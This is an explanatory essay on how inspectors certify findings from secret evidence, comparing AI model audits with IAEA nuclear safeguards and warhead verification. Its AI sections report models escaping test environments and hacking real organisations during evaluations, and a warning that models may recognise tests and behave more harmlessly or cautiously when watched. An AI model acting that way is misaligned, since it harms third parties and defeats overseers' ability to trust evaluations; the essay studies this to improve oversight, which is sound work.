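# Institutions that inspect confidential data and certify findings without revealing them

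## How a verdict on secret evidence can be believed

Some institutions examine evidence that the public may not see and publish their findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Bank supervisors use confidential loan records to test whether lenders would survive a deep recession. Statistical agencies let researchers work on individual tax and health records but release only the results. Outside assessors have recently begun similar work inside the companies that build AI models.

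Each of these arrangements has three parties. The inspector examines the confidential evidence and reports on it. The inspected party is the state, company or agency whose evidence is examined. The relying public is everyone who has to act on the finding without seeing the evidence, including citizens, governments, investors and rivals. The verdict is whatever the inspector releases, from a single yes or no to a long report with passages blacked out.

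An AI developer might say that its unpublished tests show a new model is safe, but refuse to publish them because publishing them would reveal trade secrets to competitors or dangerous knowledge to criminals. That may well be true, but the developer makes money from releasing the model, so outsiders have no particular reason to take its word.

Outsiders can check some claims about AI for themselves. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, pairs two pieces of news from that summer: an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results, with proofs that other people could check, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked into third parties' systems during testing. Unlike a proof, a statement that a model is safe doesn't include all the evidence for its conclusion. Developers do publish reports on their safety tests. But *AI companies' eval reports mostly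 don't support their claims*, a 2025 forum post, argues that the companies usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety and share too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests underestimate what the models can do.

The hacking incidents show how much outsiders depend on what a developer decides to tell them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It withheld most of the transcripts to protect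 the victims, but said it was discussing a review in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would see all the transcripts.

Holz wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science*, that there was no way to discover, reproduce or verify any of this outside the labs. That slightly overstates the case, because the security team at Hugging Face, one of the victims, had spotted suspicious activity, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) acknowledge in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. But they argue that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have found the incidents, confirmed what happened or made anyone disclose it.

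### What AI developers keep secret, and why

Four kinds of evidence matter most. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Training methods and training data are commercial secrets. Privacy law also limits who may see certain datasets, and export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. Internal test results can serve as instructions for misuse. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and a precise account of where a safeguard fails would help people break it. Incident records can expose the victims and the weak points in a company's security.

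The law permits some of this secrecy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days but exempts the reports from the state's public records law, according to *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 53 also lets developers cut trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, though ZwillGen, another law firm, warns its clients against cutting too much.

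These are mostly good reasons, but an outsider looking at a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell whether it was withheld for a good reason or to hide an embarrassing result. The share of information withheld will probably grow. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to keep some dangerous systems for internal use only, where tests of public products will miss them. They also expect developers to publish less about the risks as criminals and hostile states make more use of AI.

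### Leaks and disbelief

An institution of this kind can fail by leaking secrets, which leads inspected parties to refuse access, or by failing to convince the public, which means the inspection was wasted. Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely. A bare "yes" reveals almost nothing, but people have to take it on trust, and adding detail to make the verdict easier to believe also reveals more of the confidential data.

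Inspectors also have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators need to keep their test questions from the developer, since a test loses its value once the developer can prepare the model for it. They call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy". An AI developer may therefore have to let in an inspector who will not fully disclose what the inspection involves.

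### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows what makes a verdict informative. Suppose the public initially believes there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem. The inspector passes 95% of sound models, but also 30% of those with a serious problem.

Imagine 1,000 such models. 200 are bad and 800 are sound. The inspector passes 60 of the bad ones and 760 of the sound ones, which makes 820 passes, and 60 out of 820 is about 7%. So a pass should lower the public's estimate from 20% to about 7%. In general, if p is the starting probability of a problem, b the share of bad cases that pass and s the share of sound cases that pass, then

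P(problem, given a pass) = (p × b) / (p × b + (1 − p) × s).

Now suppose the inspector comes under pressure, say because it wants to be hired again, and passes 80% of bad models. It passes 160 bad ones and the same 760 sound ones. A model that passes now has a 17% chance of having a serious problem, only slightly lower than the 20% the public assumed before the inspection.

A pass looks the same from either inspector. If the public cannot tell which one issued it and thinks each equally likely, the pass should lower the public's estimate to about 13%. Even if the stricter inspector did the work, that drop is about two fifths smaller than it would be if the public knew so. A verdict can therefore reassure the public only as far as the public knows the inspector's error rates, which it has to learn without seeing the evidence.

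Pressure on inspectors is a familiar cause of higher error rates. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. But honest inspectors can also have high error rates, for instance when they have poor access to what they are inspecting. Outside evaluators of AI often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

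Another cause, peculiar to AI, is that the model under inspection may react to being inspected. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise a test could look harmless during evaluation and act differently once in use. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports some evidence of a milder effect. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that leading models answered slightly more cautiously, on average, when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. A model may also take an inspector working inside a lab for an employee, so the inspector may see more cautious answers than ordinary users do.

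A long enough track record would help the public find out an inspector's error rates. In the example, the strict inspector fails 180 models in 1,000 and the pressured one fails 80, so the difference would be clear over hundreds of inspections. Over ten inspections, the strict inspector would fail roughly two models and the pressured one roughly one, a difference that could easily be luck. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so it will be a long time before a record of verdicts alone can show whether an inspector is strict or pressured.

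The alternative is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as they can. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's reports, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether evaluators had done a good job inside a company if they reported only a high-level judgement. With more published, readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but could judge for themselves whether the conclusions followed from the evidence.

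Cotra also has a more basic objection, which is that developers' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI are far too vague for anyone to verify or refute, and that outsiders would do better to produce new evidence than to certify old claims. The Bayes example hides this problem because it assumes that everyone agrees on what a "serious problem" is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws a related distinction between assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests and assessments that apply the assessor's own methods. If the developer ran the wrong tests, an inspector could be right every time about whether it followed its procedure and still have nothing useful to say about whether the model is dangerous. The objection is much weaker for narrow factual claims, such as whether a company paused a training run on the date it gave.

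### Six questions

The error rates depend on how the institution works, and an outsider can find out quite a lot about that without seeing any secrets. These are the things to ask of any inspector:

1. Who chooses the inspector, and who pays?
2. What may the inspector see?
3. What may leave the room?
4. Who can block publication?
5. What happens after a bad finding?
6. How would anyone learn that the inspector had made a mistake?

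Letting developers choose their inspectors can make a pass less reliable even when every inspector is honest. The strict inspector in the example passes 30% of bad models. If the developer can quietly hire another just like it after each rejection, and their mistakes are independent, a bad model has a 51% chance of passing within two tries and 66% within three. After a pass that may have taken three tries, the chance of a serious problem is 14%, double the original figure. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around. Friendship, like money, can also compromise inspectors. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law quoted by Krywko, calls seating auditors among a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

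Access to many documents does not guarantee a good inspection. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Rules often don't specify what access an inspector should get. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels for AI audits, and at the lowest level the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. They also borrow a rule from financial auditing that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

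Limits on what inspectors may disclose protect secrets, but the power to block publication can also protect reputations. An inspected party may have a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the inspector's report before publication. METR's published findings, for example, have had to allow for redactions of intellectual property. The party may also have a silent exit, the right to leave the assessment without the public finding out. If developers can leave silently, the absence of a verdict could mean that the model failed or that nobody inspected it.

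Sometimes the public cannot even see the rules. In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of leading AI models before release, and only the participating companies know the details of the framework, according to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*. The group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages through a records request and lawsuit, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It is hard to see how an outsider could quantify the assurance that a pass under that system provides.

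A bad finding needs consequences, or the inspected party can ignore it. Freedman and Hadfield point out that drug companies do not get the final say on whether their own trial results are good enough for approval. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether AI developers' safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that works on this kind of verification.) But the more a company stands to lose from a bad finding, the more it will pressure the inspector. Many inspectors reduce the consequences by letting the company fix a problem before they publish. This is good for safety, but if the report leaves out what the company fixed, the public loses one of its few chances to see the inspector catch something.

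Mistaken verdicts can be hard to discover. A developer whose sound model fails has every reason to complain, but when a bad model passes, nobody complains on the public's behalf, and the error may stay hidden until something goes wrong or someone looks again. Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed in its own records for about three months, and the company checked them only because a competitor had admitted to something similar. Brundage and colleagues propose a standing body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

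## Nuclear safeguards: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that inspects nuclear sites in about 190 states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept checks, called safeguards, on their civilian uranium and plutonium. The inspected states have good reason for secrecy, because their nuclear companies have competitors and the designs those competitors would like to see might also help another country build a bomb.

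Most of the rules are in two model texts, both reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). INFCIRC/153, from 1972, is the template for the "comprehensive" agreement that each state without nuclear weapons signs with the agency. INFCIRC/540, from 1997, is the template for the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that choose to accept it.

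### From declaration to yearly conclusion

Under the IAEA's 1972 template, the agency's task is to detect in good time if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter states from trying. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% for most reactor fuel, or about 90% for weapons. These thresholds make the agency's task specific enough to avoid Cotra's complaint about AI developers' safety claims, which is that they are too vague to check.

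The process starts with the state's own bookkeeping. When its agreement comes into force, the state sends the agency a list of all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. It divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones where operators can measure everything that comes in and goes out. From then on it reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of each month, and after every physical stock-take it sends a list of all the batches. The agency then compares what should be there with what is there:

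material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

If an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, its books should show 520 kg. If the stock-take finds 518.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. That need not mean theft, because material sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect. The agency therefore has to state the margin of error along with the figure. In a big plant, the margin can be a problem. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

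A state could falsify its accounts, so inspectors visit to verify them. They compare the operator's records with the state's reports, measure material themselves, take duplicate samples and check that the plant's instruments are accurate. Between visits, cameras record what happens in storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. If a seal is intact, inspectors may not need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it is very hard to rebuild after a gap.

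INFCIRC/153 limits the inspectors as well as the state. On routine inspections they may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance by the state and the agency. They usually give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. The agency may also make some routine visits at random without warning. Each reactor or sealed store adds only 50 inspector-days to the state's yearly allowance of routine inspection. If the agency finds a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection of other places, but the state can dispute the need for one. In urgent cases the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can call on the state to act at once.

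The agency draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to be consistent with evidence that the state doesn't control.

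In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

### How many containers to check

Inspectors at a large store can't closely measure everything in it, so they check a random sample. This formula gives the size of the sample:

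n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, d is the number the state would have to falsify to divert a significant quantity, b is the chance the agency will accept of missing the diversion, and n is the number to check.

If a store holds 100 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four of them to divert 8 kg, so d = 4. If the agency accepts a 10% chance of missing this, b = 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 100 × (1 − 0.562) is 43.8, so the inspectors must check 44 containers.

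The reasoning is fairly simple. If inspectors check 44% of the containers, each falsified one has a 56% chance of escaping. The chance that all four escape is about 0.56 multiplied by itself four times, or 10%. (An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that inspectors never pick the same container twice, gives 9.4%.)

The number of containers inspectors must check depends heavily on how many the state has to tamper with. If each held 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100 for the same confidence. A state could instead remove 80 g from every container. Any sample would then include a falsified container, but inspectors would have to detect a shortfall of only 4%. The agency therefore combines quick tests on many items, which can find an empty or dummy container, with precise measurements on a few.

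IAEA safeguards are a rare case where an outsider can work out an inspector's error rate without seeing the evidence. Suppose that every store with nothing missing passes inspection, as do 10% of stores missing 8 kg of material. By Bayes' rule, a pass should then lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that 8 kg is missing from 20% to about 2.4%. The outsider still has to trust that the inspectors chose the sample at random and that their instruments worked. The calculation also covers only stores that the state has declared, so it doesn't measure the chance that the state has an undeclared one.

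### What the agency must keep secret

INFCIRC/153 obliges the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not share what it learns from inspections with any state, organisation or person, except that its Board and some of its staff may receive what they need to do their jobs. It may publish summary figures on a state's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the state agrees.

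The agency must also ask for as little as possible. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors have to be willing to study the drawings on the state's premises instead of taking them to Vienna, provided that they can come back for another look. The state may send its own people along on inspections, as long as they don't hold the inspectors up. It may even take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for submarines, and the agency has no right to classified knowledge of that use. (Warheads fall outside these agreements altogether, and measuring one without learning its design is a separate problem.)

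States can also object to any inspector the agency proposes, at the time or later, and the agency must then propose someone else. Iran used this right in September 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The main check on abuse is that the agency's Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board. The right to object is a weakness, but a smaller one than an AI developer's freedom to choose its own auditor, because a state that rejects an inspector still gets another from the same agency.

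The Additional Protocol lets inspectors into many more places, sometimes at two hours' notice or less, so the states that negotiated it wanted a better way to protect secrets. They agreed on managed access, which lets a state cover or restrict access to sensitive items as long as inspectors can still answer their question and the agency can still give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For example, a state can put a cloth over a machine unless the question is about what that machine does. A state can request managed access to protect commercial information, to meet safety and security requirements, or to prevent the spread of knowledge that would help others build weapons.

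The Protocol also requires the agency to have a confidentiality regime, with rules on handling information, conditions in staff contracts and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

The public sees fairly little of the agency's findings. Each year the agency publishes its overall conclusions, including how many states received the broad conclusion, but the full Safeguards Implementation Report goes only to member states. Its reports on particular countries also start out restricted. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report on Iran dated 4 June 2026, was marked "For official use only" until the Board lifted the restriction six days later. Journalists often learn the contents sooner. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)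 described a confidential report from November 2026 on the day the agency issued it. Such early coverage helps the public, but it also gives inspected states a reason to doubt that anything the agency sends to its members will stay secret.

### Inspecting centrifuge halls

These rules are hardest to apply to uranium enrichment. A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas in many tall cylinders, which pipes connect into groups called cascades. An operator could use a plant that makes reactor fuel to make weapons material instead by changing the pipework or running the gas through again. Inspectors therefore want to see inside the halls, but centrifuge designs are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets, and for good reason. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme.

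In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the US government laboratory PNNL, a former agency official recalls that when inspectors first asked to enter the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo, they were flatly refused. They could go around the outside, but that did not let them rule out diversion or enrichment to a higher level.

According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreements of this kind delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. Six states with centrifuge technology negotiated one in the early 1980s, together with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The six were the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The last three ran an enrichment business together but still struggled to agree, and by late 1981 the British and the Germans feared that the Dutch would make their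 own deal over Almelo.

The negotiators settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors work mostly outside the cascade halls, measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out. A limited number of times a year, they can demand to enter the halls, and the operator has about two hours to let them in. Inside, they check that the pipework matches the declared design, which they can do without seeing the inside of a centrifuge.

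Two hours is enough time for an operator to cover a sensitive component, but not to rebuild a cascade. Because the operator doesn't know when the next visit will come, running the plant in a forbidden configuration between visits would be a big risk.

In 2004 Brazil refused to open an enrichment plant it was building at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, to the agency on the usual terms. The agency was by then inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a US think tank. Brazil said its centrifuges were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw the machines, the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, reported at the time. The valuable part was reportedly the use of two magnetic bearings instead of one. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* adds that Brazil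 worried two hours would not be enough to hide this feature and wanted to keep screens in place.

In April 2004, Brazilian officials hid many of the centrifuge components from inspectors and let them monitor only the surroundings and the uranium arriving and leaving. On 19 October, Brazil also let them see the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels, and the head of its nuclear commission said that the agency was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access", the Arms Control Association reported. The two sides reached a compromise late that year that let Brazil shroud the bearings in the plant's first module. The plant opened in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

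Letting Brazil screen its centrifuges while inspectors could see the pipes and valves was probably a reasonable deal. Inspectors need to know where the gas can go, which the pipes and valves show, while the bearings mostly show how well the machine spins. But a panel can also hide a pipe, so the inspectors had to rely more on measuring the uranium going in and coming out. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the restrictions had raised concerns about Brazil's commitment to its treaty obligations. Brazil negotiated the screens without the managed-access rules of the Additional Protocol, and at the end of 2025 it was still not on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' list of signatories.

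### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and the agency inspected its declared sites every year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme that the agency had almost entirely missed on those visits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

The main problem was where the inspectors had been allowed to look. Their procedures gave them a good chance of detecting the loss of several kilograms from a declared store, but almost no chance of detecting a secret facility elsewhere. An accurate, clean report on Iraq's declared material could therefore badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme.

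According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, the agency began a reform effort in 1993 to check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to tell the agency about uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may take environmental samples, such as dust from surfaces, which can contain traces of undeclared work. The Protocol also allows the agency to conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

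The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the more a state has to hide, the less reason it has to accept it. At the end of 2025 the Protocol was in force in 144 states. Iran signed it in 2003 but did not ratify it, applied it provisionally for some years, and stopped in February 2021.

### Spying, leaks and the Iran dispute

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a separate body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM inspectors, equipment and intelligence. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Some of the eavesdropping had helped UNSCOM look for hidden weapons, but the United States had also gathered information for its own purposes.

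UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq for good in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq had long accused them of spying, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss. The body that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. That removes one route for spying, but not the risk that governments can learn the same things from what the inspectors report.

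On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iranian officials have accused the agency of letting confidential information reach Israel. Outsiders can hardly test that accusation because the files that might settle it are also confidential.

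The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart, but Iran declared the deal over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against the country. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

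Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, about ten significant quantities, and had verified 432.9 kg of it. By June 2026 the agency could not determine the size or location of the enriched stockpile. Satellite images had shown vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where some of the material had been stored. The agency asked to enter the complex, but Iran did not allow it.

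In November the agency still did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contained nuclear material, Reuters reported. Iran had declared the plant the day before the first attacks. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, another Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post. Iran argued that there was no solid guarantee that information from inspections would not be used for further attacks, because the United States sits on the agency's Board and would learn what the inspectors found.

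Iran's concern about the Board is reasonable. The secrecy rules allow the agency to brief the Board, which in November 2025 asked for reports on the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. That information would help someone plan an air strike. But a state that had moved its uranium to a secret weapons site would raise the same concern. It is also hard to see why inspections were impracticable at undamaged sites. When the agency reported in June 2026, Iran had let inspectors into Bushehr but not into ten other declared facilities that were undamaged in the June 2025 attacks.

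Iran's refusals have at least been on record, in one report after another. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can also act without proof that a state has diverted anything. It need only find that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, as it did for Iran in June 2025. The Board could then have reported the case to the Security Council, but it chose not to at four meetings between June 2025 and March 2026, in the hope that Iran would change course, according to a statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The rules put the burden of proof on the state, but the Board's members still have to be willing to enforce them.

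### Which tools carry over to AI

Krawec lists 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each, both for model development and for the computing power behind the models. Krawec rates the tools by how technically difficult they would be, whether they need international cooperation, who would be willing to use them and how soon they could start. The ratings are one author's judgements rather than results of trials, but the three examples discussed in detail are useful.

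The agency's database of public information gets the highest rating. It collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and software tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. Researchers could build a similar database on AI developers without asking permission.

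Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the agency more information than their agreements require, such as extra trade data. AI developers could likewise publish more about incidents, outside audits and attempts to break their safeguards. They already publish some of this, but they would decide what to include.

Inventory lists, which are the basis of nuclear accounting, receive the lowest rating. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the chips and other hardware in a data centre. This would require an authority with the power to demand such a list, and no international authority has that power for AI.

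The easiest tools to copy are the ones that involve no confidential evidence, but they aren't enough on their own. The agency could see in satellite images that vehicles were moving near the tunnels at Isfahan, but not what was in them. Public information about an AI developer could raise similar questions, for example about an undisclosed training run, and someone would still have to go inside to answer them. Krawec recommends combining public information, voluntary disclosures and outside inspections, as the IAEA does, so that each can be checked against the others.

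Even a strong authority could not apply nuclear accounting to everything that matters in AI. The method works because plutonium taken from a store is missing at the next inventory. The same is true of chips, which an inspector could count or perhaps monitor to see what they compute. But someone who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

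## Inspecting nuclear warheads without learning their design

IAEA safeguards don't cover nuclear warheads, and the treaties that limited American and Russian arsenals mostly relied on counting missiles, submarines and bombers. Inspectors can account for a warhead on a missile by finding the missile, but this doesn't work for a warhead in storage or one that a state has promised to take apart. A state could hand over a convincing dummy, let inspectors follow its dismantling, and keep the real weapon.

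To rule this out, an inspector has to confirm that the object is a real warhead. But the measurements that would confirm this, such as the mass and shape of its plutonium, are secret. The nuclear powers also cannot simply agree to share them, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries build a bomb.

### Three attributes and a row of lights

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a six-year effort to work out how the agency could check plutonium from nuclear weapons. The IAEA had to reach its own credible conclusions, and the two states had to ensure that it learned nothing about how the weapons were designed or made. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the participants first looked for a measuring technique that could not pick up secrets. They found none, so they decided to take sensitive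 measurements behind an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and shows only a result that both sides have agreed is not secret.

Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three properties, or attributes, that the equipment had to check:

- The object contains plutonium.
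- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

Bomb designers want little plutonium-240, because it gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. A low ratio therefore suggests weapons material. In 2001 the experts had not yet chosen the mass threshold, but a device that Russian scientists later built for the purpose used a threshold of 2 kg.

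An operator puts a sealed container into the device's shielded chamber. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays from the container, which reveal the isotopes inside. Another counts neutrons, and the two sets of readings together give the mass. A computer compares the results with the thresholds and turns on a green or red light for each attribute. The specification called for computers that had no hard drives and held secret readings only in memory that goes blank when the power is off. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

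*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes a three-day trial of the device in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. A 3.5 kg plutonium sample with a ratio of 0.07 turned on all three green lights. The operators also tested 1 kg samples, one of which had too much plutonium-240, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time, and the device shut itself down when the operators opened a door at the wrong moment.

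Equipment that shows so little is hard to maintain. Langner and colleagues report that two earlier American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information.

A bigger problem is that the attributes leave room to cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, researchers at Princeton and Microsoft, point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are fixed, the host (the inspected party) knows which kinds of cheating will go undetected. If a warhead contained 4 kg of plutonium, the host could remove almost half of it and still get three green lights from the Sarov device. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass if it were heavy enough. An inspector who relied only on the lights would nearly always be wrong about a host that cheated in this way, even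 if the device worked perfectly.

### Rehearsals in Norway and Britain

Britain and Norway began working together on these problems in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which the two countries swapped roles to avoid spreading real secrets. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, which had agreed to dismantle an "Odin" bomb, and British inspectors represented a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb's plutonium.

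The inspectors followed the bomb's core for several days as the hosts took the weapon apart. They checked it four times with an information barrier and got the right result each time. Between checks they relied on cameras and seals to show that nobody had swapped the core. They marked each seal with glitter set in glue, which makes a random pattern that is hard to copy, and later compared photographs of the pattern. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The hosts had also covered some of their tools, and the covers could have hidden a container for smuggling out material.

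The inspectors were highly confident that the object had gone through the declared process, but they could not confirm that it had been an Odin bomb to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". The inspectors saw documents with serial numbers and dates, but these came from the host.

In a second exercise, in December 2010, Norwegians acted as inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. This time the hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors received no building plans and that the hosts would not discuss how they had built the container. As a result, the inspectors could not identify the routes the host might use to remove material, or judge whether it could fool the radiation detector.

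The two countries concluded that inspectors and hosts should agree on detailed procedures well before a visit, because a host that has to improvise will tend to refuse. They also kept improving their information barrier, and in 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they still described it as a research tool.

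### Equipment that neither side can trust alone

Both sides have to trust the measuring device. The host has to be sure that it does not store or transmit secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it, for example to show a green light whatever is inside the container. Specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication. If the inspector brings the device, the host may suspect a hidden memory chip, and if the host looks after it, the inspector may suspect tampering. Letting the inspector take the device apart after the measurement doesn't fully solve this, because it might still contain traces of the secret readings. In the 2009 exercise in Norway, the two sides only pretended to authenticate the equipment.

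One remedy is to design the device together, so that both sides know what every part is for. Keeping the device simple also helps. Britain and Norway wrote their software in two versions, one in an ordinary programming language and one in code closer to the machine's instructions, to find out which was easier to check.

The Sarov device also had an open mode, which displayed the full readings for non-secret samples. Inspectors could compare these readings with the samples' known contents, but the comparison would be of little use if the device behaved differently in secure mode. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the designers therefore let no information pass from the computer that controlled the mode to the one that took the measurements. A rigged measuring program would have had no signal to indicate when to falsify readings.

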